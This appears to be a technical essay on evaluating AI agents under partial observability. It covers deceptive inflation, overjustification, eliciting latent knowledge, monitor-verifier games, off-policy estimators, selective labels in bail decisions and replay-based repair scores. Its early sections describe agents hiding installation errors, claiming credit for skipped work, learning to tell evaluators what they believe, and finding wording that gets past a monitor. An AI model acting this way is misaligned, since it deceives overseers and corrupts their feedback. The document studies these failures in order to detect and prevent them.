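|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | 1 − 6q |
| CUDA installs | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails with normal logging | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Driver installed | −5 | 1 − 6q |

Stopping and hiding a failure leave the same log, so they get the same estimate. For any penalty r, that estimate is 1 − q(5 + r). Hiding a failure pays when this is above −4, which means when

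q < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a short log conceals a failure before the agent stops hiding failures. The chance that CUDA installs does not affect this threshold.

Suppose that chance and q are both one half. Trying with normal logging has a true average return of 3.5, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. Hiding errors has a true average return of 3, but the evaluator estimates it at 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation.

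More suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But an evaluator with q = 0.9 would rate that short log at −4.4, so the agent does better by trying CUDA anyway with normal logging, which averages −2.5. Trying it just to show the evaluator that no error is being hidden is called overjustification. When the chance of success is positive but below one third, no level of suspicion makes ordinary training produce the right policy.

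An agent can also get credit for work it didn't do. In a second example, installing the NumPy package leaves no message when it succeeds, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without a NumPy message means the installation succeeded. If the agent skips the installation, its true return is 1, but the evaluator estimates 5.5. If it tries to install the package, its true return averages 3, but failures show up in the log, so the estimate is only 2.75.

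In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the CUDA formula predicts and matched the NumPy prediction in all but four cases. Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. This change produced the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed, though they consider one of those three successes luck.

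Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is not always enough to infer the evaluator's goals, because different goals can lead to identical feedback. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The feedback therefore depends only on an average of how much the evaluator values success with the messages on and success with them off, and a reward model could wrongly assign a high value to the latter.

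The idea of rewarding failure could also apply here, although neither group of researchers makes the connection. When q is one half, a short log gets −2 and an openly logged failure gets −4, so a bonus of more than 2 for logging a failure would make it better for the agent to be honest. Too large a bonus would encourage the agent to attempt installations that are likely to fail.

### From hidden states to hidden alternatives

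Lang and colleagues prove their theorem for facts about the world that the evaluator can't see, and do not discuss actions the agent rejected. Extending the theorem to rejected alternatives is an inference that depends on treating the agent's set of options as part of the state.

Suppose a purchasing agent knows of suppliers A, worth 70, and C, worth 40. A search costing 5 would turn up B, worth 90. The evaluator wants to minimize regret plus search cost, so the true return is the negative of that sum. Searching and signing with B returns −5. Signing with A without searching returns −20, but the evaluator sees only a shortlist of A and C. If they give probability q to a missing supplier worth 20 more than A, they estimate the return at −20q. When q is below one quarter, this estimate is higher than −5, so the agent gains by not searching, which is deceptive inflation.

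Now suppose there is no B, and the agent knows it. The agent's best choice is to sign with A straight away, for a return of 0. But if q is above one quarter, the agent gets a better estimate from the evaluator through overjustification, in this case by paying 5 for a pointless search that proves the shortlist was complete. An agent that leaves suppliers out does best when the evaluator has never considered that any might be missing, because then q = 0.

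This inference works only if the evaluator judges the choice against the other options. An evaluator who cares only about a contract's value, and sees it correctly, makes no error that the agent can exploit. When comparing two runs of the same purchase, this evaluator would prefer 85 from searching and signing with B to 70 from signing with A. The problem arises when no run includes B, or when the evaluator has to decide whether 70 was good for that purchase.

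### Learning to predict the evaluator

An evaluator could ask the agent what B would have been worth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can make an agent answer such questions honestly. The paper defines an honest answer as the value the agent considers most likely. The evaluator can't see the true value, so they reward answers that match their own best guess.

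If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every sufficiently capable agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe. Suppose the evaluator always forgets that some price quotes leave out shipping, and so gets one question in ten wrong. An agent that reports the right answers earns the reward 90% of the time, while one that has learned to predict the evaluator's mistake earns it every time. If the same number of mistakes came at random, the agent couldn't predict them, and honest answers could still earn the most reward.

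The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy under every possible change in its environment, which is an idealisation. The agent and its developers must divide the world into the same variables, and each question must be about the value of one variable. The best policy must differ between some environments, and the answer must not affect the reward by changing anything else in the world. This condition fails if the company acts on the answer and then rewards the agent for the result, so the theorem applies better to questions asked after a purchase than to advice given before it.

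A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would elsewhere. Honest agents and agents that predict the evaluator behave identically in training, so training that rewards only behaviour may produce either. Friedl and colleagues prove that a dishonest agent is possible but give no probability for it.

They do not discuss rejected alternatives, but B's value can count as one of their hidden variables. The company never learns that value, so its feedback on answers about B is always a guess. If those guesses follow a pattern, the agent can learn it.

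### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, propose a remedy on the evaluator's side. A second model, the monitor, reads the agent's full trajectory and either describes a deception or reports none. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim. The monitor earns +c for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. The agent loses reward in proportion to what the monitor earns from exposing it. The agent and the monitor keep learning, while the verifier stays fixed.

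Li and colleagues prove that, if the verifier is perfect, the monitor is accurate and the agent is honest in every equilibrium of this game, provided that honesty is compatible with the best true performance and the expected penalty exceeds the agent's gain from deceiving. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its expected score is never off by more than half of c and the penalty is large enough to offset those errors.

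They first trained three small language models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, until the models scored highly through deception, and then tested the method on them. In a role-playing task, the agent had a hidden motive or had made a mistake, and a user asked about it. In SearchQA, it answered factual questions and could open a forbidden source that contained the answers. In WebShop, it bought products and could use two forbidden shortcuts. The table compares the method with the best alternative for each model.

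| Agent | Deception in role-play: best alternative / new method | SearchQA success without cheating: best alternative / new method | WebShop success without cheating: best alternative / new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.4% / 6.3% | 21.3% / 38.2% | 17.2% / 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% / 9.4% | 27.6% / 46.8% | 15.6% / 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% / 7.2% | 37.6% / 47.4% | 80.5% / 85.9% |

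Use of the forbidden tools fell to about zero. A monitor with 3 billion parameters supervised the largest agent about as well as one of the agent's own size. The role-playing results are less certain, with reported margins of 17 to 19 percentage points. On WebShop, the largest agent did almost as well with a monitor that gave the same kind of criticism but did not learn.

In other settings, monitors often failed if they didn't learn. With one such monitor, deception first fell and then rose sharply, because the agent found wording that got past the monitor and training reinforced it. Without a simple check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record, the verifier approved about half of the false claims, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

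Li and colleagues report that their verifiers meet the error limit in the theorem. But the theorem limits worst-case error, and their figures are twice the larger of two average error rates, so the verifiers could still miss some kinds of deception.

The method is also better suited to hidden actions than to hidden alternatives. Opening a forbidden source leaves a trace that the monitor can quote. If the agent saw B in its search results and left it off the shortlist, the monitor could quote that too. But if the agent never looked for B, the record contains nothing to quote, and the verifier would reject the accusation. The evidence also depends on what the agent tries during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that a model's exploration can affect which alternatives its trainers learn about.

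## Estimating untried actions from logged decisions

Even an agent that favours supplier A will sometimes sign with B, and those purchases are evidence about how B would have performed when the agent chose A. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how well a different policy would have done, without running it. Its three standard estimators fail under different conditions.

### The three estimators

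Suppose a log holds n purchases, and record i contains the situation sᵢ, the action aᵢ and the reward rᵢ. The agent that produced the log followed a policy μ, and the evaluator wants to know the value of another policy, π. If each purchase is a single decision, that value is

V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a ∣ s) Q(s, a)]

The evaluator knows π but not the action values Q(s, a).

An outcome model replaces Q with a prediction. The evaluator fits a function Q̂ to the records and averages its predictions for the actions that π would take:

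V_model = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a ∣ sᵢ) Q̂(sᵢ, a)

The answer is only as good as the predictions, and they are weakest for the actions that the logged agent rarely took.

Inverse propensity weighting, also called importance sampling, needs no predictions. It counts each recorded reward according to how much more often π would take that action than μ did:

V_weight = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ ∣ sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ ∣ sᵢ)

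In situation s, action a enters the log with probability μ(a ∣ s) and then gets the weight π(a ∣ s)/μ(a ∣ s). On average μ cancels, which leaves the value the evaluator wants:

Σₐ μ(a ∣ s) · [π(a ∣ s)/μ(a ∣ s)] · Q(s, a) = Σₐ π(a ∣ s) Q(s, a)

The cancellation works only if μ is above zero wherever π is, which is the overlap condition. The evaluator must also know μ or estimate it well.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

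V_DR = V_model + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ[rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)]

Given overlap and enough data, it is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

All three estimators normally require the log to contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. They also assume that B would perform as it did in the log even if the new policy bought from it far more often, which would be false if B could handle only two orders a month.

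### Ten purchases

Suppose an agent picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and an evaluator wants to estimate the value of the policy "always B" from a log of ten records. B always brings 90, but the evaluator doesn't know this. Purchases from A get a weight of 0 because they would never occur under the new policy, and those from B get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5.

Weighting gives (5 × 90 + 5 × 90)/10 = 90 if B appears twice, but 5 × 90/10 = 45 if it appears once. If an outcome model predicts 80 for B, the doubly robust estimate with one purchase from B is 80 + 5 × (90 − 80)/10 = 85.

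| Purchases from B among the ten | Chance of such a log | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 27% | 45 | 85 |
| 2 | 30% | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 20% | 135 | 95 |
| 4 | 9% | 180 | 100 |

Over many such logs, both methods average exactly 90. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 57, and the doubly robust estimate has one of about 6, because the doubly robust method applies its weights to an error of 10 instead of a reward of 90.

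A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In this example, the result is 90 if B appears at least once, and there is no estimate otherwise.

A doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the assumed probability or the guessed value is correct. Suppose the evaluator believes that the agent picked B 10% of the time, when the actual rate was 20%, and guesses that B's value is 80, when it is 90. Each purchase from B then gets a weight of 10, and the weighted estimate averages 180. The doubly robust estimate averages 100, because its average error is the product of the two mistakes, (0.2/0.1 − 1) × (90 − 80) = 10.

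### Why long runs break the weights

Most agents take many steps in a run, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ ∣ hₜ) / μ(aₜ ∣ hₜ),

where hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the logged one to take each action in a 20-step run, the weight of that run is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

Suppose a run has 20 steps, each offering two actions. The logged agent picks each action half the time, and the new agent picks the first 75% of the time. Each step then multiplies the run's weight by 1.5 if the logged agent picked the first action and by 0.5 if it picked the second. The weights average 1, but a typical run, with ten of each action, has a weight of only about 0.06. The average therefore depends on rare runs with very large weights. The largest weight, about 3,300, occurs when the logged agent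 picks the first action at every step. This happens in about one run in a million, so most logs won't contain such a run.

Over 20 steps, the average squared weight is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 logged runs give about as much information as 12 runs of the new agent. With 40 steps, they give less than a single run would.

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes, but a single run with a large weight may still determine nearly all of it. The doubly robust estimator uses the same weights to correct its predictions, so good predictions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

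Language models add a further difficulty because each action is a text, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If one model gives each token a 10% higher probability than another does, the ratio of their probabilities for a 100-token text is about 14,000. Much of this ratio may come from differences in wording that don't affect the result, such as two ways of phrasing the same order. An evaluator can avoid some of this by recording the decision ("order from B") and estimating how often each agent makes it, in any wording.

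### Missing alternatives and missing information

If the logged agent never bought from B, every record gets zero weight, so weighting estimates the value of "always B" as 0. The doubly robust estimator returns the model's estimate of 80 uncorrected. Neither number is evidence about B's value, which could still be anything from 0 to 100.

The log is more useful for evaluating a policy that only sometimes departs from it. Suppose A brings 70, B could bring anything from 0 to 100, and the new policy would pick A 70% of the time and B 30%. The new policy's value must lie between 0.7 × 70 = 49 and 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 79.

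An agent that always takes the action it rates highest leaves a log without overlap. Its developer can prevent this by making it sometimes choose at random, though this leads to some bad purchases. Sending 5% of orders to C, which is worth 30 less than A, would lower the average value of a purchase by 1.5. In a sandbox, the evaluator can instead replay the decision with a different action.

If the agent used information that nobody recorded, the estimates can be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. Suppose B brings 110 when it has spare capacity and 70 when it doesn't, and each happens half the time, so "always B" is worth 90. The agent learns about B's capacity in a chat that the company doesn't save. It picks B 35% of the time when there is spare capacity and 5% of the time when there isn't, which is still 20% overall. Seven of every eight purchases from B are then made when it has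 spare capacity, so the purchases average 105. All three estimators will converge to 105 instead of 90, however long the log is.

Saving either the chat or the agent's actual probability of choosing B at each decision would solve this. Weighting with the true probabilities, 35% and 5%, gives 90 on average even if nobody knows why they differed. Companies can record these probabilities for a software agent, which courts can't do for a judge deciding whether to release someone. But outside evaluators often can't get them, because the providers of many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities.

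### A simulator learned from logs

Two methods from 2026 avoid dividing by the probabilities of long texts. One, from *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), trains a simulator of the environment on logged runs and lets the new agent act inside it.

At each step, the agent reads a simulated observation, such as a web page, and chooses an action. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, then generates a numerical summary of the next page. It produces the summary as a whole, whereas simulators that write the page token by token can make an early error and carry it through the rest of the page. Another part of the system predicts the reward, and the estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs.

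As the model removes noise, it also shifts its output towards pages on which the new agent's later actions would be likely. Exact reweighting would also divide by the logged agent's probabilities. Liu, Xiong and colleagues treat these as unknown and leave them out, which they say keeps the simulated runs close to the recorded ones. This shortcut could distort the estimates, because the next page on a real website depends on what the agent clicked, not on what the agent would be likely to do on that page.

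They tested the method on four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that take several lookups), ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (online shopping). For each published agent, they made five versions by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real benchmark and checked whether estimates from other agents' logs ranked the versions in the same order. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse.

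| Test | Diffusion simulator | Importance sampling | Importance sampling, normalised | Doubly robust | Fitted outcome model (FQE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one agent | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| ALFWorld, earlier agent | 0.67 | −0.82 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.80 | −0.70 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
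| HotpotQA, two agents | 0.81 | −0.52 | 0.13 | −0.64 | 0.12 |

The simulator was the only method with a positive correlation in every test. The weighting methods had the logged agent's real token probabilities but still did badly, because the weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Normalised weighting matched or beat the simulator three times, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to ties that arose when weights became too small for the computer to represent. A simpler outcome model gave every version of an agent the same estimate because it didn't account for the agent's own choices.

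These results are weaker evidence than they look because five of the six tests rank only five versions of one agent. An evaluator who assumed that more random actions bring worse results would probably have got most of the order right. For the earlier ALFWorld agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 1. The test with two differently trained HotpotQA agents is more demanding, and its interval runs from 0.23 to 1.

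A correct ranking doesn't show that the values are correct, since every estimate could be too high by the same amount. Errors can also build up from one step to the next, and the method doesn't limit how large they get. Its developers suggest using it to rank candidate agents, then running only the best or closest ones in the real environment.

### Borrowing ratings from similar answers

The other method, by Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, applies when people have rated answers from an old model and the evaluator wants to know how they would rate a new one. The new model's answers already exist and only the human ratings are missing. Small language models can score all the answers cheaply, but they make mistakes. The estimate is their average score for the N new answers, plus a weighted average of the errors they made on the n rated ones:

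V = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new answer j) + Σᵢ wᵢ[g(old answer i) − ĝ(old answer i)]

Here g is the human rating and ĝ is the small models' score. The formula has the same shape as the doubly robust one, but the weights come from embeddings instead of probabilities. An embedding is a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other. Xiang and colleagues compute one for each prompt and answer, then choose the weights that bring the rated answers as close as possible to the new ones. They measure closeness using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, as the least total distance that weight would have to move to turn one collection into the other.

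In the simplest version, each new answer's share of the weight goes to the nearest rated answer. Suppose people gave one rated answer a 1 where the small models gave it 0.6, and gave another a 0 where the small models gave it 0.2. If three of four new answers are nearest to the first and the other is nearest to the second, the correction is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. With equal weights, it would be only 0.1. In practice the method smooths the weights, so each new answer's share is spread over several nearby rated answers.

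Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The task was to estimate how often people preferred the model's answers to those of a set of opponents. The table gives the average error in percentage points when a weighted combination of small models was used as the judge.

| Model under evaluation | OTROPE | Equal weights | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | One large judge, no correction |
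|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human answers | 7.1 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 41.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 27.2 | 22.8 |

The small judges had fewer than 15 billion parameters each, while the large one, DeepSeek-V3.1, had 671 billion. The large judge had no human ratings to correct it, so the comparison with it mostly shows how much those ratings help. The weighting baselines were also at a disadvantage because token probabilities weren't available and a classifier had to estimate the ratios. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten repeats, so its lead over the doubly robust estimator there is uncertain.

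OTROPE still needs overlap, but only between embeddings, so two models that never write the same sentence can still overlap if their sentences have similar meanings. If the new model produces an answer unlike any in the rated data, the method will still rely on the nearest rated answer, however far away it is.

It also relies on similar texts having similar judging errors. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only by a "not" can have nearly the same embedding but very different consequences. This would matter to a company whose agent writes "do not sign with B". The theoretical guarantee also improves slowly with more ratings. If the embeddings effectively vary in five dimensions, halving the part of the error that depends on the ratings takes 32 times as many ratings.

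Xiang and colleagues cover single answers and leave multi-step runs to future work. Their problem also differs in kind from the purchasing one, because a person can rate an answer by reading it, but nobody can rate a contract with B by reading the agent's proposal to sign it.

### Bail and selective labels

In the purchasing examples, every decision left some outcome in the log, but often one of the options leaves none. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant until trial or set conditions that can keep them in jail. The court learns whether defendants come back for trial only if they are released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders and employers have it with the applicants they reject, and a purchasing agent has it with the offers it declines.

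Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 8 of them fail to return. The failure rate among released defendants is 10%. If the judge had released all 100, the number of failures could have been anything from 8 to 28, depending on how many of the 20 jailed defendants would have failed to return.

The gap makes more lenient rules harder to evaluate than stricter ones. An evaluator can test a stricter rule by checking what the released defendants did in cases where the rule would have jailed them. A more lenient rule would release some defendants the court jailed, and there is no record of how they would have behaved if released.

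An outcome model can estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by assuming that they carry the same risk as released defendants with the same recorded features. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) explains why this assumption is doubtful. A judge also sees the defendant's demeanour, which isn't in the file, and may be right to release the people who seem responsible. The jailed defendants would then be riskier than released defendants with similar files.

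Jung and colleagues add an unseen factor to the model that can influence both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. They average over plausible strengths of that influence to get a range of answers instead of a single estimate. They tested the method on artificial datasets built from 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences. They knew every outcome in these datasets but hid some from the method. It recovered the true effects of the policies under a variety of conditions.

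They also found that a rule can be nearly optimal even when its risk estimates are wrong, as long as it ranks people correctly. If every estimate is five points too low, a court that wants to release the safest 80% will still pick the same people, but it will expect fewer failures than it gets.

### Lenient and strict judges

Another approach uses disagreements between judges. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a defendant whom one judge jailed could easily have come before a judge who would have released them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this approach, as did *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018).

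Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 fail to return. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, an evaluator has it rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and "jail" the riskiest 10, which leaves 80. The court knows whether each of the 90 returned, so the evaluator can count the failures among those 80 and compare the total with the strict judge's 14.

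| Per 100 defendants | Released | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm jails 10 more | 80 | 10 |

In this example, 8 of the 10 people the algorithm selected would have failed, so 10 failures remain. The strict judge had 14 at the same release rate, so the lenient judge's decisions combined with the algorithm's would have prevented four more.

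The comparison tests the algorithm combined with the lenient judge, because that judge has already jailed 10 people whom the algorithm has no chance to release. It can't test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also counts only failures to return, but the strict judge may have been trying to prevent something else, such as violence.

Kleinberg and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that an algorithm could lower the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

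It is tempting to get more out of the table. Moving from the strict judge to the lenient one adds 10 releases and 4 failures, a failure rate of 40%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when a calculation of this kind gives the failure rate of all defendants, including those in jail. With Z for the judge, D = 1 for release and Y = 1 for a failure, their formula for defendants with the same recorded features is

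failure rate = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges it reduces to the same 4/10.

But the failure rate of all defendants can't be 40% here, because the lenient judge's record alone shows that it lies between 18% (if none of the 10 jailed defendants would have failed) and 28% (if all of them would have). The formula is valid only if the judge's effect on a defendant's chance of release is unrelated to that defendant's risk. In this example, both judges release the safest people first, so the 10 whom only the lenient judge releases are riskier than average.

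Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most uses. They drop it, calculate the narrowest range consistent with the records, and train classifiers to do well across that range. In the example, the strict judge's record is consistent with 14% to 34%, so combining the two judges narrows the range to 18% to 28%.

A shortcut from earlier work treats a case as bad if different decision-makers consistently reject it. An evaluator who applied this to suppliers would conclude that B was bad because every agent had avoided it.

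Judges can differ in accuracy as well as strictness, and *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how this can mislead researchers. In its example, three judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and each judge gets 600 negligent people and 400 diligent ones. One judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the diligent liable, or 59% of everyone. Another finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the diligent liable, or 51%. The first judge's higher rate looks like strictness but reflects greater accuracy.

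In the paper's example, a finding of liability makes diligent people 10 percentage points more likely to be negligent later. Suppose also that it has no effect on anyone else. The judge with the higher rate finds 160 fewer diligent people liable, which means 16 fewer cases of later negligence, but makes 80 more findings of liability overall. A researcher who divides 16 by 80 will conclude that each finding of liability lowers the chance of later negligence by 20 percentage points, even though it lowers that chance for nobody.

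This mistake affects attempts to learn about people whose outcomes the court didn't observe, but not the test of the algorithm against the strict judge, which only adds up observed outcomes.

### Judges with and without a risk score

A randomized experiment can answer some questions that the choice of judge cannot. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history.

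The judge errs by releasing someone who then misbehaves, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. The court sees only the first kind of error, but the experiment still shows whether the recommendation changes the total number of errors.

Suppose that in each group of 100 cases, G people would behave if released. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 75 people, of whom 60 behave and 15 don't. The judge has therefore wrongly demanded cash from G − 60 people, for a total of (G − 60) + 15 = G − 45 errors. With the recommendation, the judge again releases 75 people, of whom 63 behave and 12 don't, which makes (G − 63) + 12 = G − 51 errors. The judge therefore makes six fewer errors with the recommendation, whatever G is.

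The recommendation must affect what people do only through the judge's decision. If the judge told people their risk scores and this changed their behaviour, the calculation would fail.

The real data cover 1,891 cases. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 24.5% of cases after seeing it, compared with 30.1% without seeing it. But the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, and the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups.

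Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how well the scores would have done without a judge, which the experiment did not test. Only cases where the scores and the judge disagreed matter for this comparison. Among the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, there were 195 in which the scores called for cash and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome of release is known. In another 89, the scores called for a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, so the outcome of release is unknown. Each of those 89 could count for the judge or for the scores, so the data can only place the difference within a range.

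That range was narrow enough to show that following the scores alone would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made when the outcome was failing to appear in court or new violent crime. Decisions based on the scores would have been harsher, requiring cash from more people who would have behaved. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

These results concern one county and treat cash bail as a single decision, although some people paid it and went free, and others stayed in jail despite a signature bond because another authority wanted them held. A commentary on the study, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), describes the underlying problem as having to use data from the same decision system that one hopes to improve. The design is easier to transfer than the findings, and a company could use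 it to test a second model's advice by showing that advice to the purchasing agent in a random half of the cases where the agent must accept or decline an offer.

### Improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Without an experiment or a strong assumption, an evaluator can sometimes prove that a rule could be improved. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study this for algorithms that must be both accurate and fair to two groups. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the rates of each decision are between the two groups.

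If judges released 90 of 100 defendants with the same recorded features and jailed the other 10, and 81 of those released returned to court, then an algorithm that would jail all 100 is wrong about at least 81 of them. Releasing all 100 would be wrong about at most 19, the 9 who did not return and the 10 who were jailed. Releasing them all is therefore better, whatever the 10 jailed defendants would have done.

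Now suppose judges had released only 40 of the 100, and 36 had returned. Jailing everyone would be wrong about 36 to 96 people, and releasing everyone would be wrong about 4 to 64. These ranges overlap, so the records don't show which rule would be wrong less often, even though 90% of the released defendants returned in both examples.

Liu, Molinari and Velez derive a test for whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm's trade-off between accuracy and fairness one of the best available. If none would, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. In the example, releasing the same share of each group would reduce errors without widening the gap between their release rates.

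The work is a preliminary draft, and its software and applications to real data are still in development. It is relevant to regulation because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes can misrepresent a system's real performance.

They can also give exact answers instead of ranges for any measure of accuracy or fairness, if the evaluator assumes that defendants with the same recorded features carry the same risk whether or not the judge released them, and that each defendant had some chance of release. The first assumption fails if a judge reacts to demeanour, and the second fails if there is a kind of defendant whom every judge jails.

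## Replay experiments that try a different action

If no agent ever bought from seller B, a log can't show how buying from B would have turned out. In a software environment, an evaluator can find out by restoring the run to the moment before the agent chose seller A, making the agent choose B, and letting the run continue. The results of several such replays give an estimate of B's value at the moment of choice.

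In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use replay to test whether one AI model can find and correct another's mistake. They built OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer, with customers, orders, stock and internal documents. In one kind of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, notice a memo that changes the promised delivery dates, and avoid confusing the customer with someone of the same name. A program then compares the final refunds, cancellations, stock and emails with the correct ones, so no person or model has to judge the result.

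### From a failed run to a score

The test has five steps:

1. An agent, called the worker, attempts a task and fails.
2. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run. It knows that the run failed but not why. It names one step and one replacement action.
3. The software restores the state just before that step by re-executing all the earlier actions, and checks that every result matches the record exactly.
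4. The software carries out the replacement and shows the worker the result. The worker continues alone until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The software repeats this step five times from the same restored state.
5. As a control, the software does the same five more times with the worker's original action in place of the replacement.

Write t for the chosen step, aₜ for the original action, a′ for the replacement and k for the number of continuations, here 5. Y is 1 if a continuation passes the final check and 0 if it fails. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

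causal repair = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

If the worker succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations after the replacement and in 0 of 5 after its original action, causal repair is 80% − 0%, or 80 percentage points. The diagnoser can't raise the score by sending the worker a plan, because the software deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement.

Causal repair estimates Q(s, a′) − Q(s, aₜ), the difference in value between two actions in the same situation when the worker makes all later choices. The best available action is at least as good as the replacement, so apart from sampling error, the worker's regret at that step is at least as large as the estimate. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method that comes closer to measuring the advantage. The agent chooses again at a step, under the same policy, and the method measures how the outcomes shift.

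In one real item from the benchmark, the worker issued the right refunds but got the customer's email wrong. The 13 diagnosers proposed five kinds of correction:

| Replacement | Diagnosers | Successes after replacement | Successes in control | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| A different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
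| Looking up one order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Looking up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| A larger refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The larger refund replaced a correct one and made success impossible. When the worker continued from step 42 without intervention, it fixed its email in three of five attempts. With only five continuations, each success rate is a multiple of 20 percentage points, so the score for a single item is rough.

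### Why a successful rerun proves little

A language model's words and actions are partly random, so an agent that failed once may succeed on the next try without any help. Suppose it succeeds on 30% of new attempts whatever advice it gets. An evaluator who allows three attempts has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of seeing at least one success, and may wrongly credit the advice.

Canale and Soulis measured this effect by restoring each failed run at a random step and repeating the worker's own action. The worker then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. A diagnoser that changed nothing scored −0.6 points with this control and would have scored 27.7 without it.

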